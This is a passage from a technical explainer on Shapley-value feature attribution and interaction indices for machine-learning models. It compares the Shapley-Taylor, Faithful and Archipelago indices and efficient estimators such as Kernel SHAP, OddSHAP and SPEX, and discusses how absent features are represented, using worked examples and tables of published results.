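E(S) = H(S) + (−1)^(k−|S|) · |S|/(k + |S|) · C(k, |S|) · Σ over all T ⊃ S with |T| > k of [ C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|) ] · H(T).

In the study room with k = 2, the only set larger than the maximum size with a nonzero dividend is the set of all three objects, whose dividend is 2. This dividend is multiplied by −(1/3)·2·(1/4) = −1/6 for a single feature and by (2/4)·1·1 = 1/2 for a pair. The book therefore gets 3 − 1/3 = 8/3, the desk and the lamp get −1/3 each, and each pair gets 1.

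| Set | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index | Faithful Shapley index |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 11/3 | 3 | 8/3 |
| desk | 2/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| lamp | 2/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| each of the three pairs | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Sum of all scores | 8 | 5 | 5 |

The Faithful scores equal the corrected Shapley interaction scores here, but the two differ for interactions among four or more features. For example, if an interaction among four features has a dividend of 1, the corrected index gives each pair 1/3, while the Faithful index gives each pair 3/10.

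The desk's −1/3 is a regression coefficient and not its effect, since the desk never lowers the score for "study room". A model with only single and pair scores has no term for an effect that needs three objects, so fitting it spreads that effect over the pairs. The pair scores then give too high a prediction on the full input, 3 instead of 2, and the single scores fall to compensate. The next table compares the sum of the scores of all sets that are present with the real output.

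| Objects present | Real output | Shapley-Taylor prediction | Faithful prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 3 | 3 | 8/3 |
| desk or lamp alone | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| book and one other object | 3 | 11/3 | 10/3 |
| desk and lamp | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| all three | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Faithful index is off by 1/3 on all six partly masked inputs. The Shapley-Taylor index is exact on three of them and off by 2/3 on the other three, so its total squared error is twice as large. With k = 3, both indices equal the dividends and the negative scores disappear.

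Dhamdhere and colleagues consider such negative scores a fault. Their example is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃ with all inputs at 1, where one would expect each feature to have an effect of 1. They report that the corrected Shapley interaction index gives 1 − c/3, but their own formula gives 1 − c/6. The score therefore turns negative when c exceeds 6, not 3. The Faithful index also gives 1 − c/6, so the same objection applies to it.

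*Faith-Shap* argues that its definition is more natural than the recursive and interaction distribution axioms because it requires only that the scores predict the value function well. But its uniqueness theorem covers only indices that solve a weighted regression, so this restriction is in effect a fifth axiom. Kim and Lee (2026) call it the "faithfulness axiom" in *TT-FSI*, a paper on computing the index quickly.

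### How the indices weight contexts

All three indices score a pair by averaging the same second differences, but with different weights, which can be worked out from the formulas for k = 2. An example from *Faith-Shap* shows the effect of these weights. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. A group of two or more produces one unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair of people in the group, and one person alone produces nothing.

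| People already present | Second difference for a new pair | Shapley-Taylor weight | Shapley interaction weight | Faithful weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −1.1 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2 to 9 | −0.1 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| **Pair score** | | **0.10** | **0** | **−0.09** |

The three indices differ even in the sign of the score. *Faith-Shap* takes −0.1 as the expected answer and criticises Shapley-Taylor for indicating that people help each other. But two people need each other when nobody else is there, and they get in each other's way only once others have joined. Shapley-Taylor puts most weight on small contexts, the Faithful index puts most on medium-sized ones, and the Shapley interaction index weights all sizes equally. The Banzhaf interaction index, which does not satisfy completeness, gives every individual context the same weight. Most contexts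 contain about half of the features, so its pair score is −0.11.

One argument for Shapley-Taylor is its treatment of a majority vote among three features, where the output is 1 if at least two features are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair has a second difference of 1 when the third feature is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find unexpected because no single feature can achieve a majority. The Faithful index also gives each pair 0 and credits each feature with 1/3, as if the features' effects were additive. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature 0.

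### Two meanings of "Taylor"

The Taylor interactions of Deng and colleagues come from a Taylor expansion of the network in its input values, whereas the Shapley-Taylor index comes from a Taylor expansion of the multilinear extension g in the probabilities that the features are present.

The terms of g below degree k give the smaller sets their dividends. For the remainder, Dhamdhere and colleagues let all these probabilities rise together from 0 to 1, which yields one integral for each set S of size k:

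I(S) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of k · (1 − t)^(k−1) · (∂ᵏg/∂z_S at the point where every probability is t) dt,

where ∂ᵏg/∂z_S is the derivative taken once with respect to each feature in S. For the desk and the lamp this derivative is 2t, because the pair matters only if the book is present. The integral of 2(1 − t)·2t is 2/3, as before. Replacing the factor 2(1 − t) by 1 gives the Shapley interaction index, and replacing it by 6t(1 − t) gives the Faithful index for pairs.

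The choice of function matters for e^(x₁+x₂). Its Taylor terms up to total degree 2 contain only about a third of the pair's interaction effect, but the Shapley-Taylor index with k = 2 assigns the whole effect to the pair, because the degree of a term in g is the number of features it involves.

Integrated Hessians, which Joseph Janizek and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the network's derivatives. It applies Integrated Gradients first to the network and then to each feature's resulting score, to find how much feature j contributed to the score of feature i. If a Taylor term has total degree k and the two features have powers κᵢ and κⱼ, the ordered pair gets κᵢκⱼ/k² of the term. A feature can also be paired with itself, so some of the credit for a joint effect can go to a single feature. In the study room, the desk gets 2/9 for its pairing with itself, although it has no effect alone. The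 second derivatives of a standard ReLU network are zero, so one has to replace its activations with smooth ones before using the method.

### Interactions in three trained models

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the Shapley-Taylor index with k = 2 to three models. The first was a convolutional network that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They masked a word by setting its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, to zero. They looked across a hundred test sentences for pairs of words with large scores, measured as fractions of the total change in the output.

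Negation produced one of the largest interaction scores, 0.778, in a sentence saying that whodunit fans "won't be disappointed". The word "A" had almost no effect alone but interacted strongly (0.48) with "crisp" at the start of a review. A sentence about a director who makes a "terrific effort" produced a score of −0.545. Dhamdhere and colleagues think the network gives less weight to praise in the third person, because reviewers usually write in the first person.

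For a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston, Dhamdhere and colleagues replaced absent features with their averages in the training data. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes. For example, when the predicted price was below average, the single features had negative scores and the pairs had positive ones, so the features together lowered the price by less than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers suspect that correlations between the features cause this.

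The third model, QANet, answers questions by selecting a passage from a text. Pairwise scores linked words in the question to words in the text, such as "percentage" to "percent". Scores for single words can show that a question word matters, but not which word in the text the model matches it with.

These are selected examples, and the paper describes its contributions as mainly theoretical. For the two language models, Dhamdhere and colleagues had to restrict the search to words that already had high scores under a single-feature method, which excluded pairs whose members each got little credit. *Faith-Shap* found similar patterns when it applied its own index to BERT, a transformer, on the task of classifying short film reviews. "Never" and "forgot" each counted against a film, but as a pair they had a score of 0.818 in its favour.

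### The Archipelago objection

*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) argues that second differences are useful for finding interactions but misleading as attributions. Its example is the review "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie". Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower the sentiment score by 2 alone, and lower it by 3 together. The second difference is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 1, so an index based on it gives a positive score to a pair of negative words. A reader may conclude that the model misunderstood the sentence.

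Archipelago separates finding groups of interacting features from assigning credit to them. It measures the strength of the interaction between features i and j by squaring their second difference and averaging over only two contexts, one with all other features absent and one with all others present. It then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups and gives each group I the score v(I) − v(∅), so "bad" and "awful" together get −3.

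Tsang and colleagues compared the scores with human labels. For sentiment, they correlated the scores of phrases in BERT's input with people's ratings of those phrases. For images, they tested how well the scores of segments in the input to ResNet152, a convolutional network, identified the segments that show the predicted object. Both tests used the top and bottom 10 percent of each method's scores.

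| Method | Correlation for phrases | Area under the curve for image segments |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 | 0.530 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.128 | not applicable |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Archipelago | 0.836 | 0.919 |

The test favours methods that score a phrase as a whole, since the people who rated "bad, awful" judged what the phrase means, not how its words interact. Integrated Gradients does well for the same reason, although it doesn't measure interactions. The results support the claim that people misread interaction scores as attributions, but they do not show that the indices measure interactions wrongly.

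Archipelago's group scores also don't show the separate effects within a group. In the study room, every pair has a second difference of 2 when the third object is present. Archipelago merges all three objects into one group with a score of 5, which doesn't show the book's independent effect of 3.

Archipelago can miss interactions entirely because it relies on only two contexts. Tsang and colleagues assume that features at their real values do not form larger interactions with features at their baseline values. A majority vote among five features violates this assumption. The output is 0 with up to two features present and 1 with three or more, so the second difference of every pair is zero in both contexts. Archipelago therefore finds no interaction and gives each feature a score of 0, although the output rises from 0 to 1.

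### Leaving out negative interactions

Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, use second differences to criticise the Shapley value itself. They rewrite a feature's Shapley value as its effect alone plus a weighted sum of its second differences with every other feature:

φᵢ = v({i}) − v(∅) + Σ over t from 0 to n − 2 of 1/( n · C(n − 1, t) ) · Σ over all j ≠ i and all T of size t of Δ_{ij} v(T),

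where T contains neither i nor j. For the desk in the study room, the effect alone is 0. The only non-zero differences are 2 with the book when the lamp is there and 2 with the lamp when the book is there. Each has a weight of 1/6, so the desk gets 2/3.

Negative differences lower the score, and Chang and colleagues consider the result an undervaluation. In their example, eight features are either present (1) or absent (0), and the output is

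max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

Feature 8 can contribute 7 and feature 4 only 4, but feature 8 has a lower Shapley value (2.5) than feature 4 (3.25) because features 5, 6 and 7 can nearly replace feature 8. The proposed remedy, Aggregated Positive Interactions, sets all negative second differences to zero. Feature 8 then gets a score of 7 and feature 4 a score of 4.

This gives up completeness, because the eight features' scores sum to 32 while the output is 11. Since a maximum has no positive second differences, each score is the feature's effect alone and doesn't reflect redundancy, which the Shapley value did at least partly. Whether 2.5 is too low depends on the question. Feature 8 could produce 7 by itself, but removing it from the full input lowers the output by only 1.

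Chang and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on BERT, using gradients to approximate the second differences. In a review that said a film "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", the approximate Shapley values put only "hardly be" among the top 20 percent of words, while their method highlighted the whole phrase. On images, its scores concentrated on fewer regions, such as the eyes and paws of a red panda. They report that KernelSHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values, sometimes did better on numerical tests. They also warn against removing negative interactions when a fall in the output is itself meaningful, as in regression.

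### Attributing an attribution

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) extends interaction scores to methods that have no value function, such as those based on a transformer's attention weights. Feature i is always present, and its score under some attribution method is the value of a game whose players are the other features. The meta-attribution from j to i is the Shapley value of j in this game. The individual effect of i is its score when all the other features are absent. This effect and the meta-attributions to i sum to its original score.

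If the original method is the Shapley value, the book in the study room scores 3 alone or with one other object, and 11/3 with both the desk and the lamp. The extra 2/3 requires both objects, so each contributes 1/3 to the book's score. The book likewise contributes 1/3 to the desk's score. The contributions in the two directions add up to 2/3, the Shapley-Taylor score of the pair, and Baniecki and colleagues prove that this equality holds for every pair when k = 2. Their proof gives a second justification for the Shapley-Taylor index without using the interaction distribution axiom.

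Under Integrated Gradients, two features can contribute different amounts to each other's scores. For x₁ + x₁·x₂² with a baseline of zero, x₂ contributes a third of the interaction term to the score of x₁, and x₁ contributes two thirds of it to the score of x₂. With only two features, this asymmetry just reflects how Integrated Gradients splits the term in proportion to the exponents, and doesn't mean that x₁ acts on x₂ inside the network.

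Baniecki and colleagues tested the approach on CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image. They combined four photographs in a grid and measured what share of the interaction scores linked each word to the right photograph, where chance is 0.25. With four objects in the caption, an attention-based method scored 0.90 with meta-attributions but only 0.25 by itself, because a single heat map for the whole caption cannot assign words to photographs. Two existing methods for pairs, which are a fairer comparison, scored 0.79 and 0.86. On the larger MetaCLIP-2 model, the better of these two and the attention-based meta-attributions both scored 0.86.

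There is less evidence for language models. Baniecki and colleagues applied meta-attributions to Gemma 3 and found plausible pairs, such as "honey" and "butter" in a request for a vegan recipe, but they describe this as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts. The method also has to recompute the original attributions on many masked inputs, and their theory assumes that absent features are replaced with baseline values.

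## The cost of computing Shapley values and interactions

Computing an exact Shapley value generally requires the network's output on every masked input. There are 1,024 masked inputs for 10 features and about a million for 20. An image cut into a 14 × 14 grid of patches has 196 features and 2¹⁹⁶ masked inputs, or about 10⁵⁹. A network that processed a thousand inputs per second would need about one second for 10 features and 17 minutes for 20, but it could not finish the image in any practical amount of time. Methods for inputs of that size must accept some error or use structure that makes most of the runs unnecessary.

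### Sampling feature orders

The simplest method samples m random orders of the features instead of going through all n!, and averages each feature's marginal contributions over the sample. Each order takes n − 1 new runs of the network, because the outputs on the baseline and the full input are the same for every order. The marginal contributions within an order always add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimates satisfy completeness even after a single order, whether or not they are accurate.

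The estimate has no systematic error. Its typical random error is σᵢ/√m, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i's marginal contribution across orders. In the study room, the book adds 3 in four of the six orders and 5 in the other two, so σ is 0.94. The typical error is 0.094 with 100 orders and 0.047 with 400, because halving the error takes four times as many orders. If σ is 0.1 for an image patch, a typical error of 0.001 takes 10,000 orders, which means almost two million model runs for an image with 196 patches.

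### Kernel SHAP and complement pairs

When sampling orders, each run helps to score only two features, the one that has just entered and the one that enters next. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses every run to score all the features. It relies on the weighted regression behind the Faithful Shapley index. When this regression scores only single features, the scores whose sums best predict v(S) are the Shapley values. The regression gives the most weight to almost empty and almost full inputs. With 196 patches, the masks that keep one patch have about 49 times the total weight of those that keep 98. Kernel SHAP draws a sample of sets, runs the network on them and solves the regression for that sample. If the sample contains every set, the result is exact.

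Kernel SHAP usually becomes more accurate if one draws every set S together with its complement N∖S. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why by splitting the value function into two parts:

v_odd(S) = ( v(S) − v(N∖S) ) / 2 and v_even(S) = ( v(S) + v(N∖S) ) / 2.

The even part never affects a Shapley value. Suppose feature i enters after the features in P and before those in R. In the reverse order, it enters after those in R and before those in P. The even part has the same value on a set and its complement, so it is equal on P ∪ {i} and R, and also on P and R ∪ {i}. The change in the even part when i enters is therefore equal and opposite in the two orders, and cancels in the average.

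In the study room, the even part is 1.5 on all six partly masked inputs and 2.5 on the baseline and the full input. It contains no information about which object matters, but it can still distort the scores when the regression uses unpaired sets. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that pairing splits the regression into separate problems for the even and odd parts, which prevents this distortion. Mayer and Wüthrich had shown in 2025 that paired Kernel SHAP recovers the Shapley values exactly when no interaction involves more than two features.

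The drawback of pairing is that m runs yield only m/2 independent comparisons. Fumagalli and colleagues note that pairing may not always help, although unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset in their comparison.

### Sparse interactions in language models

To reduce the remaining error, one can add interactions among three or more features to the regression. With 196 patches there are already 1.2 million sets of three, so one first has to find the few that matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this for language-model inputs with up to about 1,000 features. They write the value function as a sum of Fourier terms,

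v(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ N of F(T) · (−1)^|S ∩ T|,

where the sign of each term depends on whether S contains an even or odd number of the features in T. Their method assumes that the coefficients F(T) are sparse, meaning that only a few are large, and that the large ones involve few features.

SPEX runs the network on structured families of masks, chosen so that the coefficients combine into a small number of sums (256 per family in the experiments). If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient. To identify its feature set T, SPEX repeats the family with a fixed pattern of features switched between present and masked. The coefficient changes sign if the pattern includes an odd number of the features in T. After several patterns, the sequence of signs identifies T. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can still identify T if smaller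 coefficients corrupt some of the signs.

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive scores to "never" and "fails". SPEX instead detects the interaction between the two words. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. For question answering, v measures how probable the model's original answer remains when parts of the text are masked. SPEX predicted the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs up to 20 percent better than single-feature methods.

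For 100 features and interactions among up to five of them, SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs. That is far fewer than the 79 million possible sets, but still a lot for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, report equally faithful explanations with about a tenth of the runs. They noticed that when a set has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, they removed one feature at a time from each of the sets with the largest coefficients. More than 80 percent of the resulting smaller sets were also among those with the largest coefficients.

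Gradient-boosted trees learn such nested patterns well. They are sequences of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones. ProxySPEX fits these trees to the network's outputs on random masks and extracts the Fourier coefficients from them. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the quality of the fit. The same procedure works when the features are parts of a model. Butler and colleagues applied it to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and could remove more heads than they could with a method that scores each head separately.

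The nesting comes partly from the Fourier terms themselves. The study room's single interaction, 2·desk·lamp·book, contributes a coefficient of size 0.25 to every subset of the three objects. A network with only AND-type interactions would show the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't mean that the network builds large interactions out of smaller ones.

Both papers measure success on masks that keep each feature with probability one half. For a review of 400 words, such masks almost always keep between 150 and 250 words. The Shapley value gives the same total weight to every size of input, including reviews with only three or four words left. An explanation can therefore predict the outputs on half-masked reviews well and still yield inaccurate Shapley values. Conversely, Butler and colleagues mention that SHAP scores can predict these outputs worse than a constant, but this doesn't show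 that the scores are inaccurate Shapley values.

### OddSHAP

Fumagalli and colleagues combine the Fourier terms with complement pairs in a method called OddSHAP. A Fourier term belongs to the odd part of v exactly when its set T has an odd number of features, so the Shapley value depends only on those terms:

φᵢ = −2 · Σ over all T that contain i, with |T| odd, of F(T) / |T|.

For the book in the study room, the relevant coefficients are −1.75 for the book alone and −0.25 for all three objects, which gives 2 · (1.75 + 0.25/3) = 11/3, as before.

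OddSHAP runs the network on pairs of complementary sets and fits boosted trees to the outputs. It then uses ProxySPEX to pick the largest odd terms from the trees and repeats the Kernel SHAP regression with these terms added, allowing about one term for every ten runs. OddSHAP uses the trees only to choose the terms, because scores taken directly from an imperfect fit could have an error that more runs would not remove. The final regression, by contrast, becomes exact as the sample approaches all 2ⁿ sets.

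The table gives mean squared errors, multiplied by 100,000, for a budget of roughly 100 runs per feature. LeverageSHAP is an improved form of Kernel SHAP, and RegressionMSR fits boosted trees and then corrects their error by sampling.

| Model explained | Features | Runs | Sampled orders | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (film reviews) | 14 | 1,440 | 62 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
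| Vision transformer (photographs) | 16 | 1,705 | 12 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Boosted trees (cancer data) | 30 | 2,281 | 11 | 3.2 | 30 | 0.42 |
| Boosted trees (health survey) | 79 | 5,864 | 350 | 62 | 24 | 5.8 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight models, but RegressionMSR was slightly more accurate on the two that were neural networks. The other six were tree ensembles, which OddSHAP's own trees can approximate easily. The two networks had at most 16 features so that the researchers could compute the true values by running every mask. The results therefore don't show how accurate OddSHAP would be on a network with 196 input patches.

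One method that competes with OddSHAP assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. It was very accurate on several of the tree ensembles, but its error on DistilBERT was about 35 times OddSHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that interactions among that many features are negligible in the trees but not in the neural networks.

### Tensor networks

The value function is a table of 2ⁿ numbers, and a tensor network stores it as a product of much smaller tables. The simplest kind, the tensor train, has two small matrices for each feature, one for when it is present and one for when it is absent. To look up v(S), one picks the matrix that matches S for each feature and multiplies them in sequence. With 196 features and 10 × 10 matrices, this takes about 39,000 numbers instead of 2¹⁹⁶. Few tables of that size can be stored this compactly, so three recent methods make different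 assumptions to make it possible.

Hasegawa and Okada (2025) prove in *Interaction Tensor SHAP* that a parallel computer can calculate any Shapley-Taylor score in time that grows only with the square of the logarithm of n, provided the model and the distribution of replacement values are already tensor trains of manageable size. For general tensor networks, they prove that the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The work is theoretical and includes no speed measurements. A trained deep network isn't a tensor train, and Hasegawa and Okada acknowledge that the matrices needed to represent one may grow exponentially.

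Kim and Lee's method, TT-FSI, computes the Faithful Shapley index without assuming anything about the model. It uses the tensor form for the index's formula instead of for v. The weight that connects two sets in that formula depends only on their sizes, so a calculation that goes through the features one by one has to keep only two running counts. With 14 features and interactions of up to three features, TT-FSI took 25 milliseconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the exact mode of the SHAP-IQ software, and the results agreed to within 2 parts in a billion. With 20 features, TT-FSI took 8 seconds, while SHAP-IQ ran out of memory.

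TT-FSI still needs all 2ⁿ outputs, which limits it to about 25 features. Its running time doesn't depend on the model, so the 8 seconds can't include producing those outputs. Kim and Lee averaged each output over 100 sets of replacement values, which for 20 features means about 105 million model runs.

*TN-SHAP-G* is for graph inputs, such as molecules with atoms as the features. It trains a tensor network to approximate v, using one small table per atom and connecting the tables along the molecule's bonds. This assumes that the joint effects of distant atoms pass through the atoms between them and are simple enough for small tables. On molecules with up to 20 atoms, the estimated Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones, in some cases after 50 runs. Cosine similarity doesn't measure overall scale, so it would be 1 even if every estimate were twice the exact value.

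Training also takes time. For a single request per molecule, *TN-SHAP-G* took 198 seconds in total, while GraphSHAP-IQ, a method specific to graph networks, took 12. *TN-SHAP-G* was clearly faster on average only after 50 requests about the same molecule, although a shorter training run on a graphics processor lowered that number to about five.

### HarsanyiNet

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) build *HarsanyiNet*, a network whose structure makes its Shapley values easy to compute, rather than look for structure in a trained network. Each unit takes inputs from a learned set of units in earlier layers and outputs zero unless all of them are active. A unit therefore depends on a specific set of features, and masking any one of them makes its output zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of all its units.

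Such a unit is an AND of its features, so its weighted activation is all or part of a Harsanyi dividend. Splitting each unit's weighted activation equally among its features and adding up each feature's shares gives the Shapley values. The study room example would need one unit for the book, with weight 3, and one for all three objects, with weight 2. If both units have an activation of 1, the book's Shapley value is 3 + 2/3. The activations are available once the network has made its prediction, so the scores take almost no extra computation.

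On five datasets, HarsanyiNet's Shapley values differed from the true ones by about 10⁻⁷ or less, which is rounding error. For images, Chen and colleagues checked this on 12 randomly chosen features at a time. DeepSHAP and FastSHAP, which also need only one pass, had errors between 0.27 and 1.31 on the three tabular datasets. HarsanyiNet classified 99.2 percent of MNIST digits and 89.3 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Shallow ShapNet, an earlier network that also computes exact Shapley values, reached only 20.5 percent on CIFAR-10 because it allows interactions among only a few features.

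The method can't explain an existing network, since one has to train a HarsanyiNet in its place. A HarsanyiNet also can't have more interactions than units. Chen and colleagues consider this harmless because ordinary networks seem to rely on few interactions. For images, the features are locations in a grid of activations produced by an initial convolutional layer, rather than pixels. A location is absent when all its activations are zero. This baseline is part of the architecture, so changing it would require training a new network.

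### Estimation error and masking error

A computed score can be wrong because it differs from the Shapley value of the chosen v, or because v misrepresents what the network would do without a feature. More samples or a better estimator reduce only the first error. The comparisons with exact Shapley values above also measure only the first error, because both scores in each comparison come from the same v.

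A smaller estimation error is no reason to think that one way of representing absent objects is better than another. In the study room, if a 1 represents an absent desk or lamp, the marginal contributions are the same in every order, so a single sampled order gives the exact Shapley values. If a 0 represents an absent object, it takes several orders to get close to the Shapley values.

*TN-SHAP-G* includes a bound that applies to both errors. If two value functions differ by at most ε on every masked input, their Shapley values differ by at most 2ε, because each marginal contribution is the difference of two outputs. For an estimator that imitates v, one can estimate the typical difference between the estimator and v by running the network on masks the estimator hasn't seen. One can't estimate the masking error this way, because the network has no output for an input with a feature truly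 missing.

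## Ways to represent an absent feature

How to remove a feature is a separate choice from how to divide credit among features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sort 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each feature's influence. The Shapley value is one way to summarise that influence. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) presents the same framework and notes that every removal-based method relies on a function that assigns a number to each set of present features. Changing how features are removed changes this function, and therefore what the scores measure.

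### Zero, mean and blurred values

With fixed baseline values, the scores explain how the output changes as the features move from those values to their real ones. Each masked input takes a single run of the network, but what the scores mean depends on what the baseline values represent. A word count of zero means the review lacks that word, but a blood pressure of zero is impossible. A pixel value of zero is black, so a cat's black fur gets no credit even if the network relies on it.

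Replacing an absent feature with the mean avoids extreme values, but the mean may be a value that no real case has, such as 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes and colours, so a blurred patch of sky is still blue. The scores then measure only the effect of what the blur removed.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this approach Baseline Shapley and consider the freedom to choose a baseline useful. For a rejected loan applicant, one can set the baseline age to her own age, so that the scores cover only what she can change. They prove that, for a given baseline and under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies Shapley's four axioms along with demand monotonicity and affine scale invariance.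 Affine scale invariance means that scores don't change when one switches units, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit. These axioms apply to the model itself and not just to v, but they don't help with choosing the baseline.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found an error in Lundberg and Lee's claim that local accuracy, missingness and consistency uniquely determine the Shapley value. Adding the features in one fixed order also satisfies all three properties, but it assigns all of x₁·x₂·x₃ to whichever feature comes last. The theorem therefore needs symmetry as a fourth property.

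### Values drawn from the data

The marginal value function draws the absent features from the data without regard to the features present:

v(S) = the average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from the data.

The marginal expectation is the network's average output when we set the inputs in S to their real values and let the others vary as they do across the data. The resulting Shapley values are the Baseline Shapley scores averaged over baselines drawn from the data.

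One can take the values of all absent features from the same data row, which keeps the relations among them, or take each value from a separately drawn row. The choice affects the scores. If a model outputs x₁·x₂, and the two features are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability, its average output is 1/2 with whole rows and 1/4 with separate draws. The scores for the input (1, 1) then sum to 1/2 with whole rows and 3/4 with separate draws. Both methods break the relations between present and absent features, so a masked input can combine a child's age with a pensioner's income.

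The conditional value function draws the absent features from their distribution given the features present:

v(S) = the average of f(X) over cases with X_S = x_S.

The conditional expectation is the output one would expect knowing only the features in S. The masked inputs stay realistic, but a present feature also provides information about absent ones. The conditional and marginal expectations agree when the features are independent.

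The conditional function is hard to estimate. The obvious method averages the output over the data rows that match the input on every feature in S. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that precise measurements rarely repeat, so a single feature value may rule out every row except the input. In that case, whichever feature enters first gets the whole change in the output, and averaging over orders gives every feature the same score. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the data for a linear model of diabetes, all ten features got the same score. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

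### A feature and its copy

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, compare the two functions on the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In their data x₂ always equals x₁, and both are 0 or 1 with probability one half. For the input (1, 1), the value functions are:

| Features present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
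| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The functions differ only when x₂ is present without x₁. The marginal function still draws x₁ from all the data, so the average output stays at 1/2. Under the conditional function, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, and the output is certain to be 1. The Shapley values are

- marginal: φ₁ = ½·(1 − ½) + ½·(1 − ½) = 1/2 and φ₂ = ½·(½ − ½) + ½·(1 − 1) = 0
- conditional: φ₁ = ½·(1 − ½) + ½·(1 − 1) = 1/4 and φ₂ = ½·(1 − ½) + ½·(1 − 1) = 1/4

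The Harsanyi dividends show where the credit for x₂ comes from. The marginal function has a single effect of 1/2, for x₁. The conditional function has an effect of 1/2 for each feature and an interaction effect of −1/2 for the pair. The model has only one term, so this interaction reflects redundancy in the data, not something the model computes.

Many other models give the same output as f on all the data, since the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) never occur. The next table extends the example to three of these models.

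| Model | Marginal scores of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional scores of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| x₂ | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| x₁ + 10·(x₁ − x₂) | 5.5 and −5 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

Only the marginal scores differ between the models, but those in the last row are large because the model outputs 11 on (1, 0) and −10 on (0, 1), inputs it will never receive.

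### Infilling, deletion and retraining

Conditional values for images or large tables require a learned model of the data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) develops two ways to get them. The first, generative infilling, trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it, along with a second encoder that predicts the code from the present features alone. Decoding several codes sampled from the second encoder gives plausible completions of the masked input, and the explained network's average output on these completions estimates v(S).

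Infilling restores whatever the generator can infer. If a generator can draw a dog's head from its body, masking the head while the body is visible barely changes the output, so the head gets less credit than it would if it were replaced with a grey patch. Any mistake or bias in the generator also affects the scores.

The second way is to train a surrogate, a separate model that takes masked inputs and predicts the original network's output on the complete ones. If the surrogate is trained to minimise squared error, its best possible prediction is the average output given the present features, which is the conditional v(S). Frye and colleagues mark absent features with −1, a value that never occurs in their data, and the surrogate learns to treat that value as missing. The scores depend on how well the surrogate imitates the network. Training the network itself on masked inputs from the start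 avoids the need for a surrogate, but this can't be used to explain an existing network trained without masks.

Frye and colleagues compared the methods by measuring the squared difference between v(S) and the model's output on the full input, averaged over many inputs and masks.

| Dataset | Marginal sampling | Infilling | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
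| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| MNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

For the drug data, the lowest achievable error is 0.0436, so the surrogate is nearly perfect there. The true conditional function minimises this error by definition, so the table shows which method estimates that function best but gives no reason to prefer it to the marginal one. The surrogate needed about a tenth as many runs of the original network as infilling did. However, each new network needs its own surrogate, while infilling can use one generator for every network trained on the same data.

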